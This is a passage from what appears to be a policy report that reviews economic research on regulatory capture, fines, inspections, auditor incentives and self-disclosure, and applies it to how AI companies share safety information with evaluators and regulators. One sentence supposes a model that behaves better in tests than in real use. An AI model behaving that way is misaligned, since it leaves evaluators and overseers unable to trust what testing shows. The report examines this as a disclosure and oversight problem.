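Laffont and Martimort (1999) argue in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* that a government can protect itself against regulatory capture by splitting regulatory tasks and monitoring among several regulators. As Laffont explains, a regulator who finds out how profitable a firm is can either tell the government, which will then take some of the profit, or keep quiet and share the profit with the firm. With two regulators, each one's honesty makes it harder for the other to strike a deal, so the government can keep both honest at a lower cost.

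*The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) applies the idea to accidents. One monitor inspects a firm before any accident, and another investigates afterwards. The firm can take costly precautions or neglect them, and it receives a reward if no accident happens. It loses the reward if the inspector reports neglect, so a negligent firm would like to bribe the inspector. Large bribes are harder to conceal than small ones, so a larger share of their value is lost in the transfer.

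Suppose that the reward is €8 million and that a negligent firm has an even chance of avoiding an accident. The inspector's silence is then worth €4 million to the firm. Suppose also that the recipient of a bribe of €b million loses €0.05b² million of it, so a €4 million bribe is worth €3.2 million to the inspector. If one body both inspects and investigates, the firm can safely pay that bribe whatever happens later, because nobody else will investigate. The government must therefore offer the inspector at least €3.2 million for an honest report.

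If a separate investigator uncovers the truth after 80% of accidents, the firm can safely pay the inspector only when there is no accident or the investigation fails, which has a 60% chance of happening. The firm could offer €6.7 million in those cases, which would cost it the same €4 million on average. But the inspector would keep only about €4.4 million of that payment, or €2.7 million on average, so a reward of €2.7 million is now enough to keep the inspector honest.

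The gain from separation disappears if small and large bribes are equally easy to hide. Hiriart and colleagues find that separation and integration are also equivalent when the monitors are honest. They assume that the two monitors do not collude with each other. Laffont calls this assumption the "major weakness" of this family of arguments, since two regulators who colluded perfectly would behave like one.

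There is some evidence that investors expect separation to hurt companies. *Does the Separation of Regulatory Powers Reduce the Threat of Capture?* examines how investors reacted when the United States split its maritime agency in two. They expected the split to hurt shipping companies, as Laffont and Martimort's theory would predict. Their reactions do not show whether the new agencies were harder to capture.

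The argument applies to AI only if companies can win over a tester, for example by offering its staff jobs, but would struggle to win over the regulator at the same time. A tester and a regulator that answer to the same minister might not meet the second condition, because a company could lobby the minister instead.

Even where both conditions hold, the capture models support separation for a different reason from the one people usually give for AI. The usual hope is that a company will feel safe enough with the evaluator to speak freely. In the capture models, separation works by making the firm less safe, because a second official may expose what the first agreed to hide. A government that wanted this protection would let its regulator check the evaluator's work, which would remove the privacy that was supposed to encourage disclosure.

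### What the regulator gets to know

An evaluator that keeps its findings private also leaves the regulator less able to act on them. *Unification versus Separation of Regulatory Institutions* (Foarta and Sugaya, 2017) compares combining the two roles in one institution with separating them, using banking as its main example. A supervisor works to prevent a crisis, and an overseer, such as a central bank, can step in before one happens. The overseer receives an imperfect warning if the roles are combined and no warning if they are separate.

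Suppose a crisis has a 10% chance of happening and would cost €100 million, while stepping in early costs €20 million. An overseer without information does nothing, because the expected loss is only €10 million. If it has a signal that is 90% accurate whether or not a crisis is coming, it will receive a warning in 18% of cases, and half of those warnings will be correct. Acting on every warning reduces the expected cost to €4.6 million.

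But an overseer that steps in also hides the supervisor's failures, since nobody finds out whether there would have been a crisis. The supervisor then has less reason to work hard, and the public learns less about how good the supervisor is. Foarta and Sugaya conclude that a government may do best to switch between the two arrangements as the supervisor's reputation changes. Britain moved bank supervision out of the Bank of England in 1997–98 and back in 2013. The main reason given for the return was that the Bank and the separate supervisor had not shared information during the financial crisis. The comparison applies to AI if the body that can stop a release relies on the evaluator for its warnings.

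Requiring the evaluator to report everything it finds may not solve the problem, because the evaluator may then inspect less thoroughly. *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2017) models a local supervisor that inspects banks and must report whatever it finds to a tougher central supervisor, which decides whether to intervene. The local supervisor would prefer to leave moderately risky banks alone, but it knows that reporting them will trigger an intervention, so it has an incentive to inspect less.

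There is also an opposite effect, because some banks that would have met the local supervisor's standard will not meet the tougher one and go back to taking larger risks. The local supervisor then has more banks it wants to catch. Inspection increases if the two supervisors differ only a little, because this effect is then the stronger one, but it falls and may stop altogether if they differ a lot.

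In one numerical example, intervening costs the local supervisor about twice as much as it costs the central one. When the local supervisor makes its own decisions, its inspections have a 4.1% chance of uncovering a bank's true position. When the central supervisor decides, there are two possible equilibria. The chance is 1.5% in the better one, and no inspection takes place in the other. The effect on safety is small, though, with the average chance that a bank's investments succeed falling from 66.9% to 66.8% in the better equilibrium. The central supervisor still prefers to keep its power as long as some inspection continues.

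The result would hold for AI if the evaluator was much more lenient than the regulator, and the regulator had no evidence of its own and could not tell how hard the evaluator had looked. An evaluator that depended on companies' goodwill might well be lenient. One staffed by researchers who built their reputations by finding dangerous behaviour might be stricter than the regulator, and would have no such reason to avoid looking for problems. Carletti and colleagues point to remedies in the euro area, where the European Central Bank can take over the supervision of any bank and sends its own staff to lead inspection teams. An AI regulator could send its own staff to join the evaluator's tests, though companies would then be dealing with the regulator directly.

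*Optimal Supervisory Architecture and Financial Integration in a Banking Union* (2017) comes closest to the disclosure claim, because it covers what banks choose to hide. Local supervisors are again more lenient, since they ignore some of the harm that a failing bank does elsewhere, but banks have less reason to hide information from them. Having both kinds of supervisor can therefore be best, with more weight on the central one when more of the harm crosses borders. An AI evaluator could expect similar candour only if companies thought that its leniency would affect what happened to them. They would have no reason to think so if the evaluator had to hand everything to a strict regulator. Since the harm from an advanced AI model could easily spread across borders, the stricter body would get more weight by the same reasoning.

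## Experiments on people and on regulated firms

Experimenters have tested the economists' assumptions about penalties by introducing a fine, a minimum requirement or an inspection. The results conflict. Parents and laboratory volunteers often behaved worse under a small sanction, while industrial firms polluted less and had fewer worker injuries under closer inspection.

### When a fine becomes a price

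Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock. When a parent came late, a teacher had to wait with the child. After research assistants had recorded late pickups for four weeks, six of the centres, chosen at random, put up a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. Twelve weeks later they dropped the fine without explanation. The other four centres never had a fine.

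| Average late pickups per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. The rise was gradual, with the six centres averaging 6.5 late pickups each in the first week of the fine, 11 in the second, 14 in the third and 17 in the fourth.

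Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that they cannot decide between them from their data. One is that the fine gave parents information. The contract with the parents did not specify a consequence for lateness, so a parent who was late too often might have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. The notice of the fine suggested that the worst consequence was a charge of 10 shekels. On this account, parents tested this by coming late more often, saw that nothing else happened, and carried on.

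The other explanation is that the fine replaced a duty to be on time with a price for being late. Parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they should not abuse, but once it had a price, they felt free to buy as much as they liked. This explains why lateness rose. To explain why it stayed high after the fine was removed, Gneezy and Rustichini also assume "Once a commodity, always a commodity," meaning that parents kept treating the teacher's waiting as a service even when it no longer had a price.

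The two explanations have different implications for a regulator. If people were responding to what they learned from the fine, the problem was that they came to believe a small fine was the worst they could expect. The EU AI Act is less exposed to this problem, because the Commission can take a model off the market as well as fine its maker. If the fine instead made people see a duty as something they could pay to avoid, a harsher sanction in reserve might still deter them, but it would not restore their sense of obligation. An AI company whose staff had been reporting their worries to a government tester because they thought it right might begin to consider what penalty it would face for staying silent.

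The fine in Haifa was small compared with the 75-shekel fine for illegal parking or the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter charged. It was also flat, so a parent who was already ten minutes late paid nothing more for staying away another twenty. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. Only six centres, all in one part of one city, imposed the fine. Parents could not hide a late arrival from the waiting teacher, so the experiment cannot show whether fines make people conceal things.

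Attempts to reproduce the Haifa result have been inconclusive. Online respondents who read a description of the day-care situation said a fine would make them late less often, and respondents to a similar survey about declaring income for tax also said they would comply more. When the fine was removed, they went back to their earlier answers. These responses weaken the Haifa finding but do not overturn it, because people do not always do what they say they will in a survey.

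A laboratory test gives better evidence on the price explanation. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid participants in advance to do a tedious task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the pay but left a partner with extra work. Breaking the agreement carried no fine in one version, a small fine in another, and a fine proportional to the extra work in a third. Any fine went to the partner.

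On average, participants did the same amount of work in all three versions, but the fine affected two groups in opposite ways. Participants who cared about other people's earnings did less of the work when there was a fine, while those who cared mainly about their own did more. Kornhauser and colleagues then ran a fourth version in which the fine went to the experimenter, so that nobody could regard it as compensation to the partner. There, the fine made participants who cared about others' earnings more likely to keep the agreement.

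Who receives the money may therefore matter a good deal. In Haifa the fine went to the centre's owner as an item on the monthly bill, which made it look like a fee for a service. A fine for breaking a safety law usually goes to the state, and the people at risk get none of it. That is closer to the fourth version, and a company would find it harder to see such a fine as payment for the harm. A company that treats every legal cost as an ordinary business expense could still see it that way.

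### Weak and strong sanctions

If small fines backfire because they are small, larger ones should work. Gneezy and Rustichini found some evidence for this in a related experiment with rewards. They paid volunteers 60 shekels to take part and gave them 50 questions from an intelligence test. Those promised a further 0.10 shekels for each correct answer did worse than those promised nothing more. The trivial payment made people think of the work as a poorly paid job.

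Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, asked participants to play manufacturers whose factories polluted the air. Each had to decide how far to honour an agreement to cut emissions. The cuts cost money and benefited everyone. In two studies, participants cooperated less under a weak system of inspection and fines than under no system.

The second study suggested a reason. Participants tended to see the decision as an ethical one when there was no sanction, but more of them saw it as a business decision when there was one. If the fine is small and inspection is unlikely, polluting makes business sense. The results of a third study, on the strength of the sanction, fitted the idea that people who see the choice as a business decision cooperate more under a strong sanction than a weak one, because they are comparing costs.

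This implies that cooperation falls when a government introduces a weak penalty and recovers as the penalty grows. As an invented example, suppose that 60 of 100 companies would follow a safety practice out of conviction if there were no penalty. A token fine might lead 30 of those to treat the practice as optional and drop it, and persuade only 5 of the other 40 to adopt it, leaving 35 that follow it. A fine larger than the cost of the practice could bring the number close to 100. The laboratory results do not show what size of penalty would reduce cooperation most in a real industry.

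Strassmair (2008) found a similar pattern in an experiment in which participants could steal from another participant's earnings. They stole more as punishment became more likely and more severe, except when it was very severe. Selfish participants stole less as the deterrent grew, as an economist would predict, but fair-minded ones stole more. *Certainty of Punishment*, a non-random study of American chemical plants, similarly found that tougher enforcement could be counterproductive if enforcement was weak to begin with.

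A sanction can be weak even when the fine is large. Suppose that breaking a testing rule lets an AI company release its model a month early, and that the extra month is worth €100 million. If the expected penalty were €30 million, the company would still expect to gain €70 million by breaking the rule.

### Minimum requirements and goodwill

Apart from any fine, a rule may itself lead to minimal compliance by weakening people's willingness to do more than it requires. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) describes the nearest laboratory equivalent, a game in which one player acts as a worker and decides how many points from a stock to give up for an employer. The employer receives two points for each one the worker gives. Before the worker decides, the employer can set a minimum or leave the worker free to choose. The game has no fine because the worker cannot give less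 than the minimum.

Most workers gave less when the employer imposed a minimum than when they were left free to choose. Many who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. If workers were purely selfish, they would give nothing when left free, so a minimum would always help the employer. The effect on the employer's earnings depended on how high the minimum was, since a higher one forces more out of the least generous workers.

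In an invented example, three workers would freely give their employer 0, 20 and 40 points, an average of 20. If the employer imposes a minimum of 10, the selfish worker gives 10, but the other two take offence and give only 15 and 25, so the average falls to about 17. With a minimum of 25, the average cannot be lower than 25. A demanding minimum can therefore leave the employer better off than no minimum, even if it destroys all the workers' goodwill.

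Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment four times with low and medium minimums. They largely confirmed that some workers give less when the employer controls them. Unlike in the original experiment, the loss was usually too small to outweigh what the employer gained from selfish workers by setting a minimum. FORRT's replication database entry, *The Hidden Costs of Control*, therefore records the outcome as mixed. The reaction to control seems real, but it is a weak basis for predicting that a minimum standard will make things worse overall.

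The size of the hidden cost also depends on how the minimum is set. In a later version of the game, in which the two players first reached an informal agreement, the hidden cost disappeared when the minimum bound both of them. An AI safety standard that applied to every leading company, and that the companies had helped write, might cause less resentment than an order aimed at one of them.

The game lasted one round, and the players were strangers with little at stake. It is still relevant to disclosure rules for AI companies, because much of what AISI receives comes from companies that have no legal duty to provide it. A rule requiring ten documents might lead a company that had been sending two to send ten, but it might also lead a company that had been sending thirty to cut back to ten. The effect on the regulator would depend on how many companies of each kind there were and whether the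 ten documents were the right ones.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Experiments on firms have a different starting point, because the firms already face rules and penalties. In Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, the High Court set up a system of environmental audits in 1996. A plant that is likely to pollute heavily has to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The auditor can't punish the plant, but the Board can fine it or close it down.

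The system therefore kept evaluation separate from enforcement but did not produce honest findings. Plants chose and paid their own auditors, so an auditor who reported the truth risked losing the business. Auditors and plants told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). That was less than the cost of taking the readings properly, which suggests that some auditors did not take them.

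Duflo and colleagues worked with the Board on a two-year experiment covering all 473 plants in two industrial regions that came under this part of the scheme. Half the plants, chosen at random, moved to a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
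- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

Late in the second year, the agencies also checked a random sample of plants under the old system. At those plants, 29% of audits reported a reading within the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. If the limit was 100 and a plant emitted 140, someone falsifying the reading carefully would write 95, since 40 might look suspiciously low.

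The auditors' reports showed many plants barely meeting the standard. An official who had only those reports might have concluded that the plants were doing the minimum the law required, when many of them were breaking it. A cluster of results just inside a legal limit can mean that firms stop improving once they comply or that someone has adjusted the numbers, and only an independent measurement can distinguish between these explanations.

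Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, a fall of 23 percentage points. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one. The improvement therefore came from the change in their incentives and did not depend on hiring more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell at the plants in the new system. About six months after the last audit, a separate survey found that their average pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings varied). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. An honest report also put these plants at the greatest risk of punishment, because the Board kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Duflo and colleagues presume that the plants cut pollution because they expected the Board to receive reliable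 information.

This result suggests that an evaluator can be useful even when it is closely tied to enforcement. The auditors' findings went straight to a body that could shut a plant, and they became more accurate once the auditors no longer depended on the plants for work. An AI evaluator that relies on a company for access or for permission to publish is in some ways more like the old Gujarat auditors than the new ones, even if the company doesn't pay it.

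A technician can sample a factory's waste water with little help from its managers, whereas an outside tester of an unreleased AI model needs the company to supply it. The law also required the plants to admit their auditors. The experiment therefore shows that compelled disclosure can be accurate under the threat of penalties, but not what plants would have told an auditor voluntarily. It also can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants received them all together, although Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped.

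### What an inspection changes

Random inspections provide a more direct test of what happens when officials with legal powers visit a firm. According to the *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected firms "can produce highly inaccurate results". California's workplace safety agency avoided the usual bias towards troubled firms in some of its inspections by choosing workplaces at random from a list of eligible ones.

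In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces that had received a random inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) presented the main results to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or whether the firms survived.

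The cost of injuries at the inspected firms fell by more than the number of injuries, which makes a real improvement in safety more likely. If the firms had only learned to hide injuries, we would expect the number to fall by more than the cost, because a bruised hand is much easier to hide than an amputated finger. The result does not rule out some concealment.

The comparison measures the effect of an inspection, not the effect of the law itself. The uninspected workplaces were subject to the same rules and could have been inspected at any time, which may have made them safer too. During an inspection, an expert points out hazards, managers pay attention to them, and the agency can issue a fine. The 9% fall is the combined effect of all three, so it can't show that the prospect of a fine caused the improvement.

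An experiment by Norway's environmental regulator comes closer to testing the disclosure claim, because it compared what firms reported about themselves with what officials found. The regulator randomly assigned some firms to audit themselves and report the results, and others to an on-site audit. Telle (2013), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, found that the on-site audits detected more violations than the self-audits. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have had about the same number of violations to find.

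Telle takes the gap as evidence that firms under-reported. They may have feared a penalty, but the experiment had no group of firms that could report violations without risking one, so it can't show how much of the gap would remain without penalties. Some firms may also have missed violations that a trained inspector would notice. In any case, the economic models predict that firms won't report violations when they gain nothing by doing so.

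Telle also tested whether a warning alone would raise compliance. The regulator told some firms that it would audit them more often, and their compliance did not change. An actual audit substantially raised a firm's later compliance. The experiment was small, so the warning may have had an effect that it did not detect. It also measured violations, which do not necessarily change with pollution. Telle's earlier, non-randomized study, *The threat of regulatory environmental inspection*, found no effect of the threat of inspection on emissions and noted that the regulator concentrated on firms' internal procedures.

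Inspection visits can bring out information as well as improve conduct. Bjørneby, Alstadsæter and Telle (2018) studied Norwegian employers and workers who agreed to hide wages from the tax authority. The authority normally relies on employers to report wages, which fails when both employer and worker gain from a false report. Random on-site audits, which were fairly cheap, partly made up for this weakness, especially in small firms. In this case, inspectors with the power to punish got more truthful reports of information that firms were legally required to provide.

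### Why people and firms reacted differently

The size of the sanction explains much of the difference. A parent in Haifa risked 10 shekels, while a plant in Gujarat could lose its licence to operate. Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *A dissolving paradox*, observed that Norwegian authorities were lax about minor environmental violations, which were common, and made credible threats against serious ones, which were rarer. If that pattern is general, the penalties most likely to do harm are the small ones that a cautious government might introduce first to avoid frightening companies.

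Repeated dealings also matter, though they do not always help the regulator. The Haifa parents faced the fine week after week and learned that nothing worse would follow. Norwegian firms ignored an announcement but responded to a visit. Both groups adjusted to what the authority actually did. In a single round of the employer and worker game, workers have no time to learn this way and no reason to protect a relationship. An AI company that expects to deal with the same officials for years has a stronger reason to stay on good terms with them, but also more chances to learn whether they carry out their threats.

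Firms might also respond differently because they exist to make a profit. Strassmair found that selfish participants responded to penalties in the ordinary way and that the perverse reaction came from the fair-minded or generous ones, as did Kornhauser and colleagues. If companies behave like the selfish participants, they have little moral motivation for a fine to destroy. But the people who decide what to tell an evaluator are often researchers and safety staff with convictions of their own. Even if sharing remained in the company's interest, a fine could make those employees more guarded, for instance because lawyers began to read their messages first.

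The two groups of studies also measured different outcomes, so their results are easier to reconcile than they look. The laboratory games mostly measured goodwill, meaning how much a worker gave above the minimum or whether a participant kept a bargain with little to lose by breaking it. The studies of firms measured injuries, pollution and violations. A firm could become safer and less forthcoming at the same time, and the California study would detect only the improvement in safety. Burnat and Davidson's model produces the same combination if customers pay for openness.

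The experiments also had different starting points. The Haifa centres introduced a fine where there had been none, while the firms in Gujarat, California and Norway had been subject to environmental or safety laws for years, and the experimenters changed only how closely somebody checked them. If introducing those laws had destroyed some goodwill, the loss would have occurred before the experiments began and would have affected the comparison groups as well. This is a serious possibility because lateness in Haifa stayed high after the fine ended.

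The EU already has penalties for the makers of general-purpose AI models, so the experiments on firms are the better guide to the effects of closer checking there, which would probably reduce harm and make compulsory reports more accurate. If Britain introduced such penalties, it would be making a change like the Haifa centres', but with far larger sums and with companies instead of parents. No one has run a randomised experiment in which an industry moves from voluntary cooperation to enforceable rules.

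## Whether inspected and fined firms report less about themselves

Researchers who have counted firms' reports to regulators mostly find that inspections increase reporting. The clearest exception comes from an American scheme that let factories avoid a full inspection by recording few injuries.

A company can share information with the authorities in at least three ways. It can honestly file the data the law requires, admit a violation it already knows about, or volunteer an early doubt. For example, an AI company might disclose that its researchers suspect, but have not confirmed, that a model behaves better in tests than in use.

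A penalty need not affect all of a firm's decisions about reporting in the same way. Stafford (2005) points out in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* that a firm that must file reports decides both whether to file and whether to report accurately, while a firm that knows of its own violation decides only whether to disclose it. A firm that only suspects a violation must also decide whether to investigate.

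### Filing required data

In the late 1980s, every pulp and paper mill in Quebec had to report its water pollution to the environment ministry each month. Laplante and Rilstone (1996), in *Environmental Inspections and Emissions of the Pulp and Paper Industry in Quebec*, studied the records of all 59 mills from 1985 to 1990. Officials made only 54 sampling visits in those six years.

| Share of monthly reports filed | All months | Months after a mill's first inspection |
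|---|---|---|
| All 59 mills | 88% | 96% |
| The 13 mills with the worst reporting records | 58% | 88% |

The "all months" column includes the months after an inspection, so the gap between inspected and uninspected mills was wider than the table shows. Officials inspected large mills more often, and large mills also had more staff to fill in forms. Laplante and Rilstone allowed for each mill's size and the general trend over time, and still found that mills with more past inspections were more likely to file. Other differences between the mills, such as the quality of their managers, could explain part of the link.

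The mills that filed regularly also disclosed pollution above the legal limit in more than a third of their reports. To check whether the figures were honest, Laplante and Rilstone compared each monthly report with samples the mill took that month with an inspector present. For organic waste, the two averages were almost identical. For suspended solids, the reported average was about a fifth lower, but the difference could have been due to chance. With only 54 inspections, the test could easily have missed moderate cheating.

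Mills had other reasons to be truthful. False reporting was a serious crime, and experts could estimate a mill's pollution from its equipment and output. Unionised workers were also quick to tell the ministry when managers mishandled waste.

Magat and Viscusi (1990), in *Effectiveness of the EPA's Regulatory Enforcement*, also found that American mills regulated by the Environmental Protection Agency reported more often after inspections. But only 77 of the 194 pollution sources in the federal database had submitted reports, so the result describes plants that were already reporting. Helland (1998), in *The Enforcement Of Pollution Control Laws*, found that inspections encouraged self-reporting when they uncovered a violation. Helland's explanation is that firms caught in a violation file reports to show the regulator they are willing to cooperate.

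These studies measured the effect of inspections in systems that already had penalties. None of them compared a large fine with a small one, or with no fine. They show that inspections by an authority with legal powers don't necessarily make firms report less, at least when the law specifies what they must report.

### When a low figure keeps the inspector away

American employers must keep a log of serious injuries at work. In late 1981, federal safety officers and officers in several states began reading a plant's log before deciding whether to inspect the plant. If its injury rate was below the national average for manufacturing, the officer could leave without looking at the machinery.

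In a hypothetical example, a factory with 200 workers has had nine injuries that kept someone off work or on lighter duties, a rate of 4.5 per 100 workers. If the national average is 4.2, the factory gets a full inspection. The manager can avoid the inspection by leaving one injury out of the log, which lowers the rate to 4.0.

Ruser and Smith (1988), in *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries*, tested whether employers responded to this incentive. The new procedure applied only in some states and industries, so they could compare changes in reported injury rates where it applied with changes where it did not. They used data on 3,059 plants that had not been inspected, so a visit could not have made those plants safer. Depending on the statistical model, reported rates fell by 5% to 14% at the plants that might face a records check.

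Some of that fall might have been real, since a manager who wants a low injury rate can also repair a dangerous machine. But other evidence indicates that logs were inaccurate. *Assuring Accuracy in Employer Injury and Illness Records* (1988), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described a check on 200 employers in two states. Officials rebuilt the injury records from medical files, compensation claims and interviews with workers, and found that 23% of the employers had left out serious injuries. Some had misunderstood the complicated rules or been careless.

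By then the safety agency had begun to fully inspect every tenth workplace, whatever its log showed. GAO reviewed 148 of these inspections. At 50 of the workplaces, the log showed a below-average injury rate, which would previously have spared the employer a full inspection. Inspectors found at least one serious violation at 30 of these 50. One employer that the agency fined $690,000 for false or missing records in 1986 had twice avoided a full inspection because of its log.

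The agency responded by making concealment more expensive and less useful. In 1984 and 1985, it had proposed a total of $17,000 in penalties against eight employers for significant record-keeping violations. After changing its policy in 1986, it proposed $10 million against 65 employers in 21 months. In 1988, it told its officers to walk through the most hazardous areas even when the log looked good. GAO expected both changes to improve the records but had no measurements showing that they did.

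Later figures suggest the agency still did little to enforce the duty to report. Officials told GAO that nearly 220,000 employers might not have submitted their injury data in 2019. They mailed reminders to about 27,000. From mid-December 2017 to September 2019, they cited 255 employers for failing to report.

An American factory could keep inspectors away by recording fewer injuries, but a Quebec mill could not do so by reporting less pollution, because officials chose mills mainly by their size and by how long they had gone without a visit. An AI evaluator would give companies a similar incentive to underreport problems if it tested a model thoroughly only when the company's own results looked worrying. Testing some models at random would weaken that incentive, and independent measurement would help to expose false figures, as it did in the Indian and Norwegian trials.

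### Admitting a known violation

In 1995 the EPA began to offer reduced penalties to facilities that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, sets out the terms of this Audit Policy, as the agency revised it in 2000. The agency waived the whole punitive part of the fine if a facility met nine conditions:

- It found the violation through an environmental audit or another systematic review.
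- No law, permit or settlement had required it to carry out that review.
- It told the agency within 21 days of the discovery.
- It did so before anyone had announced an inspection or given notice of a lawsuit.
- It repaired any harm and corrected the violation within 60 days, unless technical problems prevented this.
- It worked out the cause and took steps to prevent a repeat.
- It had not had a similar violation within three years, and nor had its parent company's other sites within five.
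- The violation had caused no serious harm or imminent danger, and had not broken an existing order or settlement.
- It cooperated and handed over the documents that the agency asked for.

A facility that met every condition except systematic discovery still got a 75% reduction. In either case it had to pay back any money it had saved by breaking the rule. Otherwise a firm could skip a costly test on purpose, confess later and keep the savings.

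Because a facility that confesses avoids the punitive fine but must repay what it saved, some violations are much more attractive to confess than others. Suppose a facility saved $20,000 by not testing its waste, the punitive fine is $100,000, and the agency has a 10% chance of finding out. Staying silent has an expected cost of $12,000 (10% of $120,000) and confessing costs $20,000, so the facility stays silent. If it had instead saved $500 by failing to file a form, and the punitive fine were $10,000, staying silent would have an expected cost of $1,050 and confessing would cost $500, so the facility would confess.

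The record fits this prediction. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) examined the cases filed under the policy from 1994 to 1999 and found that more than 90% of the disclosed violations were failures to report or keep records. Before any reduction, the fines for disclosed violations were smaller than those for violations that regulators had found themselves. This is partly because the policy gave facilities no benefit for reporting a violation that had done serious harm.

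Looking for violations can also be expensive and risky. Pfaff and Sanchirico give the example of Occidental Petroleum, whose technicians had to monitor 140,000 possible leak points at its Texas plants, producing at least four million data points. Firms also feared that finding a problem would help a regulator find it too, as in Arlen and Kraakman's example.

#### Who confessed

Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy from 1997 to 2003. In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently been inspected or faced an enforcement action, or if the EPA had singled out their industry for closer attention. In one such campaign, the agency wrote to small steel mills and invited them to disclose their violations before it stepped up inspections.

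Stafford reached a similar result with data on about 631,000 facilities that handled hazardous waste, of which 325 disclosed a violation in 2001. Facilities that inspectors had visited in more of the previous five years were more likely to disclose, and those they had not visited in that period were less likely. However, other research on whole companies found no sign that inspections and enforcement actions increased use of the policy.

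Regulators tend to inspect where they expect trouble, so frequently inspected facilities may disclose more partly because they have more to disclose. Stafford's data could not separate this explanation from an effect of the inspections themselves. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the view that contact with an enforcer generally discourages firms from disclosing.

#### Privilege and immunity laws

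By 2001, half the American states had their own audit or self-disclosure policies. Some passed privilege laws, which stop courts and agencies from using a firm's audit documents as evidence. Some passed immunity laws, which remove the civil penalties for violations that a firm discloses, and many states had both.

Stafford found that immunity laws increased disclosure and privilege laws had no detectable effect. A typical facility had about a 0.02% chance of disclosing in a given year, and an immunity law roughly doubled it. Among the largest producers of hazardous waste, the estimated effect of immunity laws was weaker and could have been due to chance.

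Stafford's explanation is that privilege makes it safer for a firm to carry out an audit but gives it no direct reason to tell anyone the results. Similarly, a use limit for AI that kept a company's internal safety reviews out of court might encourage more reviews without leading the company to share the findings with an evaluator. The law would also need to reward or require sharing. The state laws provide no evidence about a stronger use limit, which would bar officials from acting on any fault they learned of from the company.

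States that passed these laws may also have treated firms differently from other states. Stafford's earlier study followed about 9,500 large hazardous-waste facilities from 1992 to 2001. It found fewer inspections in states with privilege alone and in states with self-disclosure policies, but slightly more in states that combined privilege with immunity. The later study controlled for each state's overall inspection rate, which partly accounts for such differences.

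#### What confession bought

Regulators seem to have inspected facilities less often after they disclosed their own violations, although the EPA never promised this. Stafford estimated that a disclosure cut a typical facility's chance of an inspection in the following year from 1.87% to 0.04%. For a facility with a recent history of violations, the chance fell from about 15% to less than 0.1%.

That reward could lead firms to use what Pfaff and Sanchirico called "red herrings", which are minor matters a facility might disclose to draw attention away from worse ones. Stafford's figures show that this could benefit a firm, but not that any firm did it. In 2001 only about one regulated facility in a thousand disclosed anything, so the practice can't have been common.

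A disclosure would deserve this reward if it showed that the firm was policing itself well. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) found that facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, had better compliance records after disclosing violations. A later version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), found strong evidence of this improvement only among facilities with clean past records. Among facilities with a history of problems, disclosure did not predict later conduct. If the same is true of hazardous waste, regulators reduced inspections most for the facilities whose disclosures were the least useful for predicting conduct.

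### The race to confess in cartels

Competition authorities offer a more generous deal to firms that face much larger penalties. A cartel is a secret agreement between competitors to fix prices or divide up customers. Under the US Justice Department's leniency programme, the first member to confess and cooperate escapes criminal prosecution, while the others face heavy fines and their managers may go to prison. In 1993 the department made this protection automatic for a firm that came forward before any investigation began, and extended it to the firm's cooperating staff.

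The programme works by making cartel members afraid that another member will confess first, and this fear leads to confessions only if the fine is large enough. Suppose that two firms would each gain $15 million by keeping their cartel going, the fine is $100 million, and investigators have a 10% chance of catching them without a confession. Each firm's expected fine is $10 million, so both stay silent. If one firm thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will confess first, its expected fine from staying silent rises to $28 million, and it does better to confess and escape the fine. If the fine were only $20 million, the same suspicion would raise the expected fine to $5.6 million, and the firm would stay silent.

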